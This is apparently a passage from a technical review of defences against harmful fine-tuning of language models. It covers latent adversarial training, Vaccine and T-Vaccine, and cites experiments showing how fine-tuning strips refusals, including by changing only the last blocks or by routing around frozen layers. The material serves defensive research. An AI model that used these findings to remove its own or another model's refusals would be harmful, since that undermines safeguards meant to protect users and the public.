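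Researchers have relied on this reasoning without stating its conditions. Huang and colleagues designed their training method, Vaccine, to withstand the drift they had described. While the model learns to refuse, Vaccine perturbs the output of the attention module in every layer. It limits the combined size of these perturbations with a single bound and computes them in one gradient step. Perturbing every layer leaves smaller gaps than perturbing four, but the method still depends on the drift being within the bound and on one gradient step coming close to the worst case.

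Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) build on Vaccine in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*. They write that the region around the activations in which Vaccine keeps a model safe is "exactly the neighborhood that a later harmful fine-tuning step would explore". They offer this as part of the rationale for their method but do not prove it. Whether it is true depends on the size and position of the shifts that a particular fine-tuning run causes.

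### Why neither kind of robustness contains the other

Take a model with one weight w and one prompt x. Its activation is wx, and the model refuses when the activation is above zero. Suppose an adversary can either shift the activation by up to 1 or change the weight by up to 0.4.

With w = 0.3 and x = 10, the activation is 3. No shift of size 1 can lower it to zero, but lowering the weight by 0.4 makes the activation −1, and the model complies. This weight change shifts the activation by −4, four times the bound. With w = 5 and x = 0.1, the activation is 0.5. Lowering the weight by 0.4 reduces it only to 0.46, but a shift of −1 reduces it to −0.5, and the model complies. The first model is robust to the activation adversary but not the weight adversary, and the second is the reverse.

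The weight adversary succeeds in the first case because the activation shift is the weight change multiplied by the weight's input, and nothing keeps that product below ε. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu et al., 2021) derives a bound on such shifts for small classifiers. If every entry of a weight matrix can change by up to ε₂, each entry of the matrix's output can change by up to ε₂ times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. With 128 inputs of 0.5 each and weight changes of up to 0.01, each output entry can change by up to 0.64. Later layers pass this change on and can enlarge it.

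An activation adversary has a different advantage because it can choose a new perturbation for each prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues compute a separate one for every training example. Suppose two prompts have activations that differ by a vector of length 0.1, and the adversary adds a vector d of length 1 to one and −d to the other. A single weight change that produced both shifts would have to turn the input difference of length 0.1 into an output difference of length 2, stretching it by a factor of 20. Small weight changes cannot do that, so LAT covers many combinations of shifts that modest fine-tuning could never cause.

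The same distinction appears in work on sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model against small worst-case changes to its weights so that it performs better on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) points out that each training example has its own worst-case weight change. Calculating them separately takes too much computation, so the standard method uses one change for a whole batch of examples. Fine-tuning likewise has to use one weight change for every prompt.

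Robustness to activation perturbations depends only on what the weights compute, but robustness to weight changes also depends on how the weights store that computation. Suppose the part of a model after a trained layer multiplies the activation by two weights in turn. The weights are 1 and 1 in one model, and 100 and 0.01 in another. Both models multiply by 1 overall, so every perturbation of the activation has the same effect in both, and LAT treats them as equally robust. But lowering the second weight by 0.02 makes the first model multiply by 0.98 and the second by −1, which reverses the second model's answer.

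Cicek and Soatto (2018) observed something similar in trained networks in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*. They trained three networks of different widths to separate two groups of points in the plane, using a method that makes the output insensitive to small input changes. The networks had the same decision boundary and almost identical outputs, so they were equally robust to input changes. But when Cicek and Soatto moved the weights step by step in the direction that raised the loss, the narrowest network, with 1,000 units per layer, failed after fewer steps than the widest, with 10,000.

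Tsai and colleagues compared robustness to input perturbations with robustness to weight changes in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Networks trained against input perturbations were at least as vulnerable to weight changes as ordinary networks. Training against weight changes did not improve robustness to input perturbations. Only training that penalised sensitivity to both together improved resistance to a joint attack. These networks had four layers and no attention, and the input perturbations changed images rather than activations, so the result supports the general argument more than any prediction about refusals.

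Akram and colleagues provide a little evidence for language models. They combined Vaccine's perturbations with a method that trains against a simulated harmful weight update. After harmful fine-tuning, the combined method's answers received the best score from an automatic content checker, but the weight-based method alone kept the highest refusal rate, at 50 per cent. Because they tested ten prompts with one training run per method, they report this as a pattern, not an established effect.

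The two kinds of robustness are not unrelated. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, consider a network whose first step multiplies its input x by a matrix W. They prove that:

sensitivity to x ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × sensitivity to W

Sensitivity here means how fast the output changes under very small changes to W or x. A network with low sensitivity to W also has low sensitivity to x, provided that W is not too large and x is not too small. The reverse does not follow. Suppose x is a single number, W is a column with entries 1 and 0, and the output is five times the second entry of Wx. Changing x never affects the output, because the second entry of Wx stays at zero. But changing the second entry of W from 0 to 0.1 moves the output by 0.5 when x is 1.

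Robustness can thus pass from weights to inputs more readily than from inputs to weights, but LAT would need it to pass from inputs to weights. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a version of the weights-to-inputs result that allows for rescalings, such as (1, 1) to (100, 0.01), that change the weights but not the function. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that, in experiments on image perturbations, training against weight changes alone made models more robust to altered inputs. This conflicts with what Tsai and colleagues found for their small networks, so the link may depend on the model and the method.

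The link is also weaker inside a transformer. Ma and Ying's inequality holds only when x affects the output solely through Wx, but a transformer block also passes its input along the residual stream. Perturbing the activation can therefore change the output without going through the block's matrices. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning can fail when someone changes a model's activations.

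### Constant shifts

Adding the same vector to an activation on every prompt is equivalent to changing a bias, as in Xu and colleagues' formula, so fine-tuning can do it. The adversary in LAT can do it too if the vector is short enough. LAT therefore has the best chance of helping when fine-tuning mostly adds a constant vector.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studied models that learn scattered facts in fine-tuning and then act on their implications in unrelated tasks. In many of the published cases, LoRA had in effect added a constant steering vector to the activations, which pushed the model toward a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same behaviour, even in a backdoor task, where the model seemingly has to behave differently depending on whether a trigger is present. These tasks were chosen to study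 surprising generalisation, and they don't show that fine-tuning that weakens refusals also amounts to adding a constant vector.

Adding a constant vector to the activations can also reproduce much of the effect of fine-tuning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors improved models' scores on mathematics problems about as much as full training did, for nearly every combination of model and dataset. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps, which the paper attributes to its finer control, compared with a fixed vector, over what it adds to the residual stream.

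Adila and colleagues explain why a fixed rule for changing activations cannot reproduce every weight change. Their rule adds a linear function of the activation to the activation after a block. At that point the activation is x + F(x), where x is the block's input and F(x) is the MLP's output, so the rule changes both parts together. Fine-tuning the MLP's last matrix changes only F(x). Each method can therefore produce functions that the other cannot, and training the rule and the weights together gave accuracy up to 3.8 per cent better than either alone. On average, the rule alone still came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training only 0.04 per cent as many parameters.

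This does not contradict the exact rewriting, in which the added vectors can depend on the prompt. The adversary in LAT can also choose different vectors for each prompt, so the form of a weight change does not prevent LAT from covering it on a given prompt. The limits on the size and location of the perturbations still apply, even to a constant shift. A bias change also shifts activations at the answer's tokens, while Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary perturbs only the prompt's tokens. If all the prompt's tokens share one bound, as their formula more likely means, a constant vector added to each token of a 100-token prompt can have a length of at most ε/10.

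## Whether the change stays within the trained bound

LAT's protection carries over to a fine-tuned model only if fine-tuning shifts the activations at each trained layer by at most ε. The size of this shift depends on how far the weights move and which activations they act on, and the effects add up from block to block.

### What sets the size of the shift

Take a single weight matrix whose input is the vector h. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, the output shifts by ΔW h, and the length of that shift has an upper limit:

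‖ΔW h‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the input and ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm of the change, the largest factor by which ΔW can scale a vector's length. Small weight changes can cause large shifts because activations are long vectors. If h has 4,096 entries of size about 1, its length is about 64, and a ΔW with a spectral norm of 0.04 can shift the output by up to about 2.56.

For most combinations of matrix and vector, the actual shift falls well short of the limit, because a matrix lengthens only a few directions by its full spectral norm. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, show that gradient training is different. One gradient step on one example changes the matrix by

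ΔW = −η g hᵀ

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of h, so h lies exactly along the direction that ΔW lengthens most, and the shift reaches the limit.

For example, let η be 0.1, h be (3, 4) and g be (1, 0). ΔW then has the rows (−0.3, −0.4) and (0, 0). Its spectral norm is 0.5 and h has length 5, so the shift can have length at most 2.5. The actual shift is (−2.5, 0), which reaches this limit. A second prompt with the activation (4, 3), nearly parallel to h, gets a shift of (−2.4, 0). A third with the activation (4, −3), at right angles to h, gets no shift.

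A gradient step therefore shifts the activations of the prompt it trained on as far as a weight change of that size can, and it shifts those of other prompts according to how closely they resemble the trained prompt's activations. Yang and colleagues prove this first for one step in a network of plain matrix multiplications, then extend their analysis to several steps, several inputs and nonlinear networks. Fine-tuning on harmful requests will shift the activations of similar requests a lot for the size of the weight change. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may shift them much less, if the activations for the two kinds of prompt are different enough.

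The shifts also accumulate across blocks. In the jailbreak models of Sheshadri and colleagues, eight blocks separate the trained layers 8 and 16. Suppose, for illustration, that the bound is 2, that fine-tuning makes each of these blocks add an extra vector of length 0.4, and that later blocks pass these vectors on unchanged. If all eight vectors point the same way, their sum has length 3.2, which exceeds the bound. If their directions are independent, they are nearly at right angles to each other because the space has thousands of dimensions, so their sum has length of about 0.4 × √8, or 1.13, which is within the bound. The sum exceeds the bound when the average cosine between pairs of vectors is above about 0.3.

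Real fine-tuning probably falls between these extremes. Every block is trained on the same loss, and a gradient step pushes each block's output against the gradient at that point in the residual stream. Neighbouring blocks have similar gradients because each block only adds to its input. The extra vectors should therefore share a common component, whose size will vary with the model and the data. Later blocks can also stretch or turn what earlier ones added, so the simple sum is only a rough estimate of the total change.

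Changes from successive training steps add up too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that during fine-tuning on harmless data, the weights drift cumulatively toward directions that weaken safety. Steps that partly agree in direction move the weights further than steps that cancel out. In the illustration, even independent vectors leave the ball once each reaches a length of about 0.71, less than twice the original 0.4. The weights may settle before then, because gradients shrink as the model fits its examples. But only cost limits how many steps a fine-tuner takes, or how many new examples they add once the model has learned the old ones.

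### Vaccine and T-Vaccine

Vaccine is the most direct attempt to make activation robustness cover fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues developed it in 2024 for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. Some customer data may be harmful, and the company cannot see it in advance, so it has to build the protection into the model beforehand.

Huang and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves activations. They ran their refusal-training prompts through the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning, and took the L2 norm of the difference in each attention module's output. They call this norm embedding drift. It grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, and so did the model's loss on its refusal examples. In one run, the drift began to climb at around step 1,000 and the loss after about step 1,500. Huang and colleagues concluded that drift is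 the probable cause of the broken refusals. The timing fits that explanation, but the drift could also be a by-product of other changes from fine-tuning.

Each step of Vaccine's training takes two passes through the model. The first pass computes the gradient gₗ of the refusal loss with respect to the activation at every layer l. The second pass adds a perturbation at each layer and updates the weights to lower the loss with the perturbations in place:

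perturbation at layer l = ρ × gₗ / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

In Vaccine, all L layers share the bound ρ. If ρ is 2 and a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths of 5 and 12, their perturbations would have lengths of 0.77 and 1.85. If the gradients were equally long across 32 layers, each layer's perturbation would have a length of only about 0.35. Huang and colleagues describe LAT as aimed at the same optimisation problem as Vaccine.

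They then fine-tuned the protected models on 1,000 examples, of which 0 to 20 per cent were harmful and the rest came from a sentence sentiment classification task. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a moderation model classifies as unsafe. The Vaccine model scored 43.8 before fine-tuning, so its refusals were already poor. It scored between 42.2 and 42.8 with up to 5 per cent harmful examples, 48.2 with 10 per cent and 56.6 with 20 per cent. A model with ordinary refusal training scored 55.2 with 10 per cent and 60.0 with 20 per cent. The 3.4-point gap at 20 per cent is about what chance alone could produce with 500 test prompts.

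More data had a similar effect. With 5 per cent harmful examples, the Vaccine model's score rose from 41.4 after 500 examples to 55.4 after 2,500. We would expect this pattern if mild fine-tuning stays within the trained bound and stronger fine-tuning exceeds it. The pattern does not prove this, because the method does not tie ρ to the measured drift, and that drift is a plain difference in activations rather than the induced shift.

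Fine-tuning caused less drift in the Vaccine models than in the ordinary ones. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the activations drifting less, not only from the model tolerating the same drift. The argument that robustness carries over from activations to weights predicts this tolerance, but it doesn't explain why training on perturbed activations would also reduce drift.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that Vaccine perturbed too many layers. The harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.6 when they perturbed only about the first 20 of the 32 layers, compared with 23.75 when they perturbed all of them. This suggests that Vaccine does not work simply by covering more of the places where fine-tuning can shift activations, since perturbing extra layers should then not have hurt. One possible reason it did is that the layers share a single ρ, so perturbing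 the later layers leaves smaller perturbations for the others. Liu and colleagues think that the last layers matter little for safety and that perturbing them interferes with training.

Their successor method, T-Vaccine, chooses the layers automatically. Every 200 steps, it measures the length of the gradient at each layer on a small set of harmful examples and assigns each layer a probability proportional to that length. At each step, it draws eight layers at random using these probabilities, perturbs and trains them, and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

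Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a Llama 2 model of the same size, again with 1,000 fine-tuning examples. Their safety data differed from that used in the original Vaccine experiments, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. The table gives the harmful scores after fine-tuning.

| Safety training before fine-tuning | No harmful examples | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 40% harmful |
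|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 82.2 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.0 | 14.4 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| Vaccine | 1.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| T-Vaccine | 0.8 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 |

T-Vaccine clearly helped. With 20 per cent harmful examples, the effect of ordinary refusal training had almost disappeared, while T-Vaccine kept the harmfulness score at 30.3. It lowered accuracy on the customer's task by about 2.5 points on average. But its harmfulness score rose with every increase in harmful data, and 400 harmful examples made almost half of the answers unsafe. Both groups tested their own methods, fine-tuning only with LoRA and for a few thousand steps in the main experiments. A 2026 benchmark has since tested T-Vaccine independently.

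### Raising the bound

If fine-tuning moves activations beyond ε, a developer might train with a larger ε. Huang and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.01 to 10 and reported the harmful score after fine-tuning and accuracy on the customer's task.

| ρ | Harmful score | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 |
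| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 |

Larger bounds protected better, but raising the bound ρ from 2 to 10 reduced the harmful score by only 4.8 points and lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, on a task that only involves classifying sentences as positive or negative. The loss on refusal examples after fine-tuning was lowest at a ρ of 2 and rose again at larger values. Huang and colleagues explain that a model has more difficulty converging when the perturbations are larger.

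Another experiment used random noise instead of gradient-based perturbations. The strongest noise reduced the harmful score to 16.6, but task accuracy fell to 46.6 per cent, worse than guessing between two answers. A low harmful score can therefore result from the model no longer working properly.

T-Vaccine's protection varied erratically with the bound ρ. The harmful score was 14.8 at a ρ of 1, 19.8 at 4, 10.6 at 5 and 16.6 at 6. Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbations can be too strong as well as too weak. But these scores appear to come from single training runs, and they vary too much to identify a best value from the table.

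LAT has similar problems. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the result depended strongly on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size. To keep training stable, they had to mix in ordinary training on harmless examples and handle calculations that returned no valid number.

There is also a limit on how large ε can usefully be. Suppose that, at a trained layer, the activations for a harmful prompt and a harmless prompt with the same number of tokens are a distance of 5 apart, measured over all tokens. An adversary with an ε of 5 can turn the first set of activations into exactly the second. The remaining blocks then receive the same input for both prompts, so the model has to begin both answers in the same way. If it refuses the harmful prompt under that perturbation, it must also refuse the harmless one. A developer who wants a useful model therefore can't train it against perturbations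 longer than the distance between prompts that need different answers. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because it can teach the model to answer both prompts.

The developer also doesn't know how much drift the bound has to cover. In the experiments on Vaccine, drift grew with the share of harmful data. The effect of the same fine-tuning can also vary widely between models. Liu and colleagues gave four models ordinary refusal training and then fine-tuned each with 10 per cent harmful examples. The harmful scores were 68.3 for Gemma 2, 30.9 for Llama 2, 11.6 for Vicuna and 2.6 for Qwen2. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports similar variation among guard models, which classify text as safe or harmful. After the same harmless fine-tuning, its measure of drift at the last layer tested was 48.6 for one model, 46.0 for another and 17.2 for a third. This is almost a threefold difference,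 though the measure is not a distance in the units of ε.

How much drift a model's refusals can survive is also uncertain. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, report that even light random noise in the weights or activations can substantially weaken a model's safety behaviour. They suggest that ordinary safety training may leave a sharp boundary between refusing and complying, so a small movement can cross it. Training with perturbations should push that boundary outward, but any finite ε only raises the number of steps or examples needed to cross it, and the fine-tuner chooses that number.

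### When fine-tuning may stay inside

Many people who fine-tune a model do not want to remove its safeguards. They use a modest amount of data on a narrow task and stop when the model performs well. Their weight changes may be small, and the activations they train on may differ from those for harmful requests, so the shift fine-tuning causes on a harmful request could easily be smaller than ε. The size condition then holds, and LAT's training is relevant to the fine-tuned model.

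Some results support this. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data does not necessarily make a model less safe, and that the effect depends on the model and the data. In the T-Vaccine experiments, fine-tuning on harmless sentiment data left the harmful scores at about 1 for every model that had received safety training. However, the model with ordinary refusal training did as well as the others, so the perturbations do not explain the low scores. Fine-tuning this mild may leave a model safe with or without LAT, so a test that uses only such fine-tuning cannot show that LAT helped.

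*When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent across four benchmarks. The drift was high in all layers beyond 65 per cent of the model's depth. These results suggest that the shifts need not be small or confined to a few layers, though they do not show whether a model trained with LAT would have stayed robust.

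A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can also limit how far the weights move. Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine with EWC, a method that penalises changes to weights that matter for what the model learned earlier. On the sentiment task, a moderate penalty reduced the harmful score from 48.2 to 44.6, close to its level before fine-tuning, and accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 92.2 per cent. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same penalty did not help, and the harmful score was 70.0, compared with 69.4 without the penalty. A much stronger penalty brought the score back down to 42.8, but it mostly prevented the model from learning the customer's task. The model solved only 6.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 20.2 per cent without the penalty.

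A company can also restrict the direction of the weight changes as well as their size. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect the inputs that harmful prompts send to one weight matrix in a block and find the directions in which those inputs hardly vary. They let fine-tuning change only how the matrix responds to those directions, so ΔW h is close to zero for the harmful prompts they collected, even when ΔW itself is large. They also penalize changes in the activations, and report the lowest harmful scores among the methods they compared. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without either restriction.

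### Measuring the shift

A developer can measure whether their fine-tuning run stayed inside the ball. This requires the original model, the fine-tuned model, the bound for each trained layer, and a set of harmful prompts that were not used in LAT or the fine-tuning.

1. Run the fine-tuned model on each prompt and record its activations at every trained layer.
2. Use the original blocks to calculate the induced shift at each trained layer from those activations.
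3. Compute its length with the norm used in training, over all the prompt's tokens together or for each token separately, and compare it with ε.

Suppose the bound is 2 at each layer, and fine-tuning shifts the activations on one prompt by 0.9, 1.4, 2.6 and 1.1 at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The shift at layer 24 exceeds the bound, so the guarantee no longer applies to that prompt, although the model may still refuse it. The developer should report the share of prompts that exceed the bound at any layer. An average over prompts could hide the few for which the safeguard has failed, and an average over layers would hide the shift at layer 24, since the four shifts average only 1.5.

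Researchers already make related measurements. Peng and colleagues record how the original model represents a held-out set of harmful prompts and penalise departures from this during fine-tuning. They compare features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation down into a few active components, rather than whole activations. *RefusalGuard* (2026) measures how strongly harmful prompts still activate the part of activation space linked to refusal, and whether fine-tuning has changed that part itself. These quantities are better indicators than length of whether a shift is in a dangerous direction. But neither is the induced shift, so a developer cannot compare either directly with ε.

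The check is limited by its choice of prompts. Peng and colleagues point out that holding activations steady on a reference set still leaves the weights free to change. For a new prompt with input h′, the shift can be as long as ‖ΔW‖ × ‖h′‖, and small shifts on the reference set do not guarantee that this product is small. A run could stay within the bound on a hundred prompts and exceed it on a request unlike any of them. The check is more convincing when the prompts are varied and the spectral norms of the weight changes are also small.

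Measuring the shift also comes too late to protect an open-weight model, because the developer never sees most of the fine-tuned copies. Before release, the developer can only try a range of fine-tuning runs and record when the shifts exceed ε. A company that sells fine-tuning can measure the shifts in every customer's model, but testing directly whether the model still refuses is simpler. The measurement is most useful for interpreting that test. If a model refuses after fine-tuning and its shifts are within ε, LAT may be the reason, and a comparison with a model trained without LAT can test that. If it refuses although its shifts are well outside ε, the trained bound cannot explain the result. If it complies although its shifts are within ε, one of the other conditions must have failed.

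## Whether the change goes around the trained layers

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with a harmful request without changing its activations at any trained layer. Suppose the activation at the last trained layer is h = (3, 1), and the rest of the model is a single weight vector, w = (1, 0). The model refuses when its refusal score, w·h, is above zero. Here the score is 1×3 + 0×1 = 3, so the model refuses.

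With a bound of 2, the adversary in LAT can add any vector of length at most 2 to h. The most damaging choice is (−2, 0), which lowers the score to 1, so the model refuses under every permitted perturbation.

Someone then fine-tunes the model to comply and changes only w. The score falls fastest when w moves directly against h, so a gradient step subtracts a multiple of h from w. With a step size of 0.4, the new weights are:

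w′ = w − 0.4h = (1, 0) − (1.2, 0.4) = (−0.2, −0.4)

The new score is −0.6 − 0.4 = −1, and the model complies. The activation is still (3, 1), because w acts on it only after the model has computed it. A developer who measured the induced shift would get zero.

LAT may still slow this down. Suppose it had raised w to (10, 0). The score would then be 30, or 10 under the worst perturbation. The squared length of h is 10, so each fine-tuning step of the same size lowers the score by 4, and the refusal would end after eight steps instead of one. A larger margin against activation shifts therefore gives some margin against weight changes, but the fine-tuner can still take eight steps.

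### Blocks and tokens outside the training

In a real model, w stands for everything after the last trained layer. In the jailbreak models of Sheshadri and colleagues, that is blocks 31 and 32 and the output matrix, which turns the final activation into next-token probabilities. w covers much more of the model in the 2024 experiments of Casper and colleagues, who settled on attacking a relatively early layer in transformers. In their text classifier, they attacked layer 3 of 24, which left 21 blocks after it.

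LAT covers the blocks between trained layers better, because any effect that a change in block 12 still has at layer 16 is part of the induced shift there. However, such a change can also affect the answer through attention. Suppose fine-tuning makes block 12 add a long vector to the prompt's activations and block 15 subtract it. At layer 16, the shift at the prompt's tokens is zero. But while the model writes its answer, attention in blocks 13 to 15 reads the prompt's activations with the vector in them and carries the effect into the activations of the answer's tokens.

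In refusal training, the adversary adds vectors only at the prompt's tokens. The model computes the first token of its answer from the activation at the prompt's last token, which the adversary perturbs, and each later token from the activation at the answer token before it. The activations at the answer's tokens also change during LAT, because attention carries the effect of the perturbed prompt forward, but the model never trains against a vector added to them directly. Fine-tuned weights can add such a vector each time the model writes a new token.

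The answer still has some protection, since the LAT models also became more resistant to prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the answer. But prefilling changes the activations only through text and leaves the weights unchanged. The gap may also be specific to training on prompts and answers. For unlearning, the formulas of Sheshadri and colleagues add the perturbation to the activations of the text that the model should forget, which is not split into a prompt and an answer.

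### Freezing the weights behind refusal

To test whether fine-tuning can get around a protected part of a model, researchers have frozen that part during fine-tuning. LAT leaves every weight free to change, but if refusal disappears even when the protected part is frozen, changes elsewhere were enough to remove it.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, froze individual weights in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They first scored every weight by how much it contributed to refusals. The weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary tasks made up only about 3 per cent of the model. The researchers then froze varying shares of the highest-scoring weights and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instruction-following examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse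 afterwards.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights clearly helped only when there were ten fine-tuning examples. With 100 examples, the model failed to refuse 89 per cent of the requests even when two thirds of its weights were frozen. These scores count every answer without a recognised refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so some of the answers may have been harmless.

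Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the frozen weights, but they did not look for them. Alternatively, the unfrozen weights may have changed the inputs to the frozen ones, so that the old refusal mechanism was intact but no longer triggered. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can end refusal without altering the weights that contribute most to it, but not whether the new behaviour bypasses those weights. It also does not show which layers are responsible, because the frozen weights were in every layer.

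### Refusal lost in the last blocks

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured where in the model fine-tuning undoes refusal. They fine-tuned six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on up to 100 harmful examples. None of the models had been trained with LAT.

They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's at every prompt and answer token, then let the later blocks run with their fine-tuned weights. If the model refuses again, the changes in the later blocks are not enough by themselves to prevent refusal.

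In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0 to 31, restoring the activations at layer 12 brought back at most 5 per cent of refusals, while restoring them at layer 15 brought back 77 to 91 per cent. In a control that copied in activations from a harmless prompt, refusal stayed at 10 per cent or less, so overwriting activations does not produce refusals by itself.

They then froze layers 0 to 17, which include layer 15, and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Llama 3.1 originally refused 92 to 96 per cent of harmful requests. After this fine-tuning it refused at most 1 per cent, the same as without the freeze. The other five models, each frozen up to its own recovery layer, refused at most 4 per cent. Freezing the same number of layers at the end of the model did not preserve refusal either.

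The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 as they froze more layers. The second column gives, for each of three training runs, the first layer at which restoring the original activations brought back at least half of the refusals.

| Layers frozen | Layer where refusal returns |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0 to 23 | 29, 30, 29 or later |
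| 0 to 27 | 30, 30 or later, later than 30 |

This is good evidence of a new route. When no layers were frozen, fine-tuning also changed the late layers, but restoring the model's original activations at layer 15 made it refuse again, so the late changes were not enough to stop it from refusing. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, changes to the late layers were enough. The average change to each unfrozen matrix also grew, to as much as 1.57 times its size in the unrestricted run. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the recovery layer at 15, so the route moved only when the freeze reached the layers that fine-tuning normally relied on.

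Lee and colleagues ran this full series on one model. On the others, they tried a single boundary, and the recovery layer moved to between two and nine layers above that boundary.

They also trained a simple classifier on the original models' activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it to the fine-tuned models. It ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with a score between 0.75 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned models still represented the difference but no longer refused the harmful prompts, which resembles the example in which h stayed the same and w changed. However, versions of three of the models from before any safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so the difference probably comes from pretraining and not from refusal training.

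In the experiments closest to LAT's uncovered region, only the last two layers could change. On a 32-layer model, such fine-tuning leaves the first 30 blocks unchanged, so on the same text the induced shift would be zero at all four layers that Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed, for both prompt and answer tokens. The table gives the results after fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. Refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model refused in recognisable and coherent words. Unsafe is the share of answers that a separate classifier rated harmful. Each range covers three training runs.

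| Model | Refusal before fine-tuning | Refusal, last two layers changed | Unsafe, all layers changed | Unsafe, last two layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 92–96% | 0–1% | 93–98% | 63–71% |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 99–100% | 1–4% | 90–95% | 8–20% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 99–100% | 33–50% | 83–91% | 10–17% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 99–100% | 71–78% | 90–93% | 0–1% |
| Yi 1.5, 9B | 93–94% | 1–6% | 84–99% | 39–64% |
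| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 97–99% | 6–13% | 92–97% | 0–3% |

On Llama 3.1, changing two layers almost eliminated refusal and made about two thirds of the answers unsafe. If the layer numbers in the LAT experiments start from 0, only the last block is uncovered, but changing that block alone also reduced Llama 3.1's refusals to at most 3 per cent. On Qwen 2.5, most refusals disappeared but almost none of the answers were unsafe, and the larger OLMo model mostly kept refusing. Changing the last blocks therefore produces many unsafe answers in some models and few in others, and a developer cannot tell which without testing.

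The other freezing experiments also show that a loss of refusals can overstate the harm. With each model frozen up to its recovery layer, the share of answers that neither refused nor counted as unsafe rose from 7 to 30 per cent. About two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning.

Protecting one region also worked when there was little harmful data. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, Llama 3.1 still refused 91 to 96 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on five harmful examples, compared with at most 5 per cent without the freeze. The protection had collapsed by 25 examples. After fine-tuning on a set of 100 examples, the frozen model refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests when 5 of the examples were harmful, but only 8 to 14 per cent when 15 were. Freezing these layers would help a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident. LAT may also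 be useful when there is little harmful data, even if it leaves other routes open, but these experiments did not test LAT.

### Suppressed and removed capabilities

Changing two blocks can restore harmful answers only if the rest of the model can still produce their content. A hundred examples are hardly enough to teach a model a wide range of harmful subjects. So fine-tuning in these experiments created a new route to a capability the model already had.

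In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning affects abilities they had built into small models. They trained a transformer to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared exactly once more than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. Afterwards, it did badly at counting "a", as if it had lost the ability.

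When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model with small steps, it kept its ability to count a. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its accuracy at the task, and a linear classifier could read the count of a from the activations between blocks. They call the small change that fine-tuning added a wrapper, meaning a local change on top of an existing capability that alters the model's outputs but leaves the capability intact. Larger training steps sometimes changed the underlying computation more.

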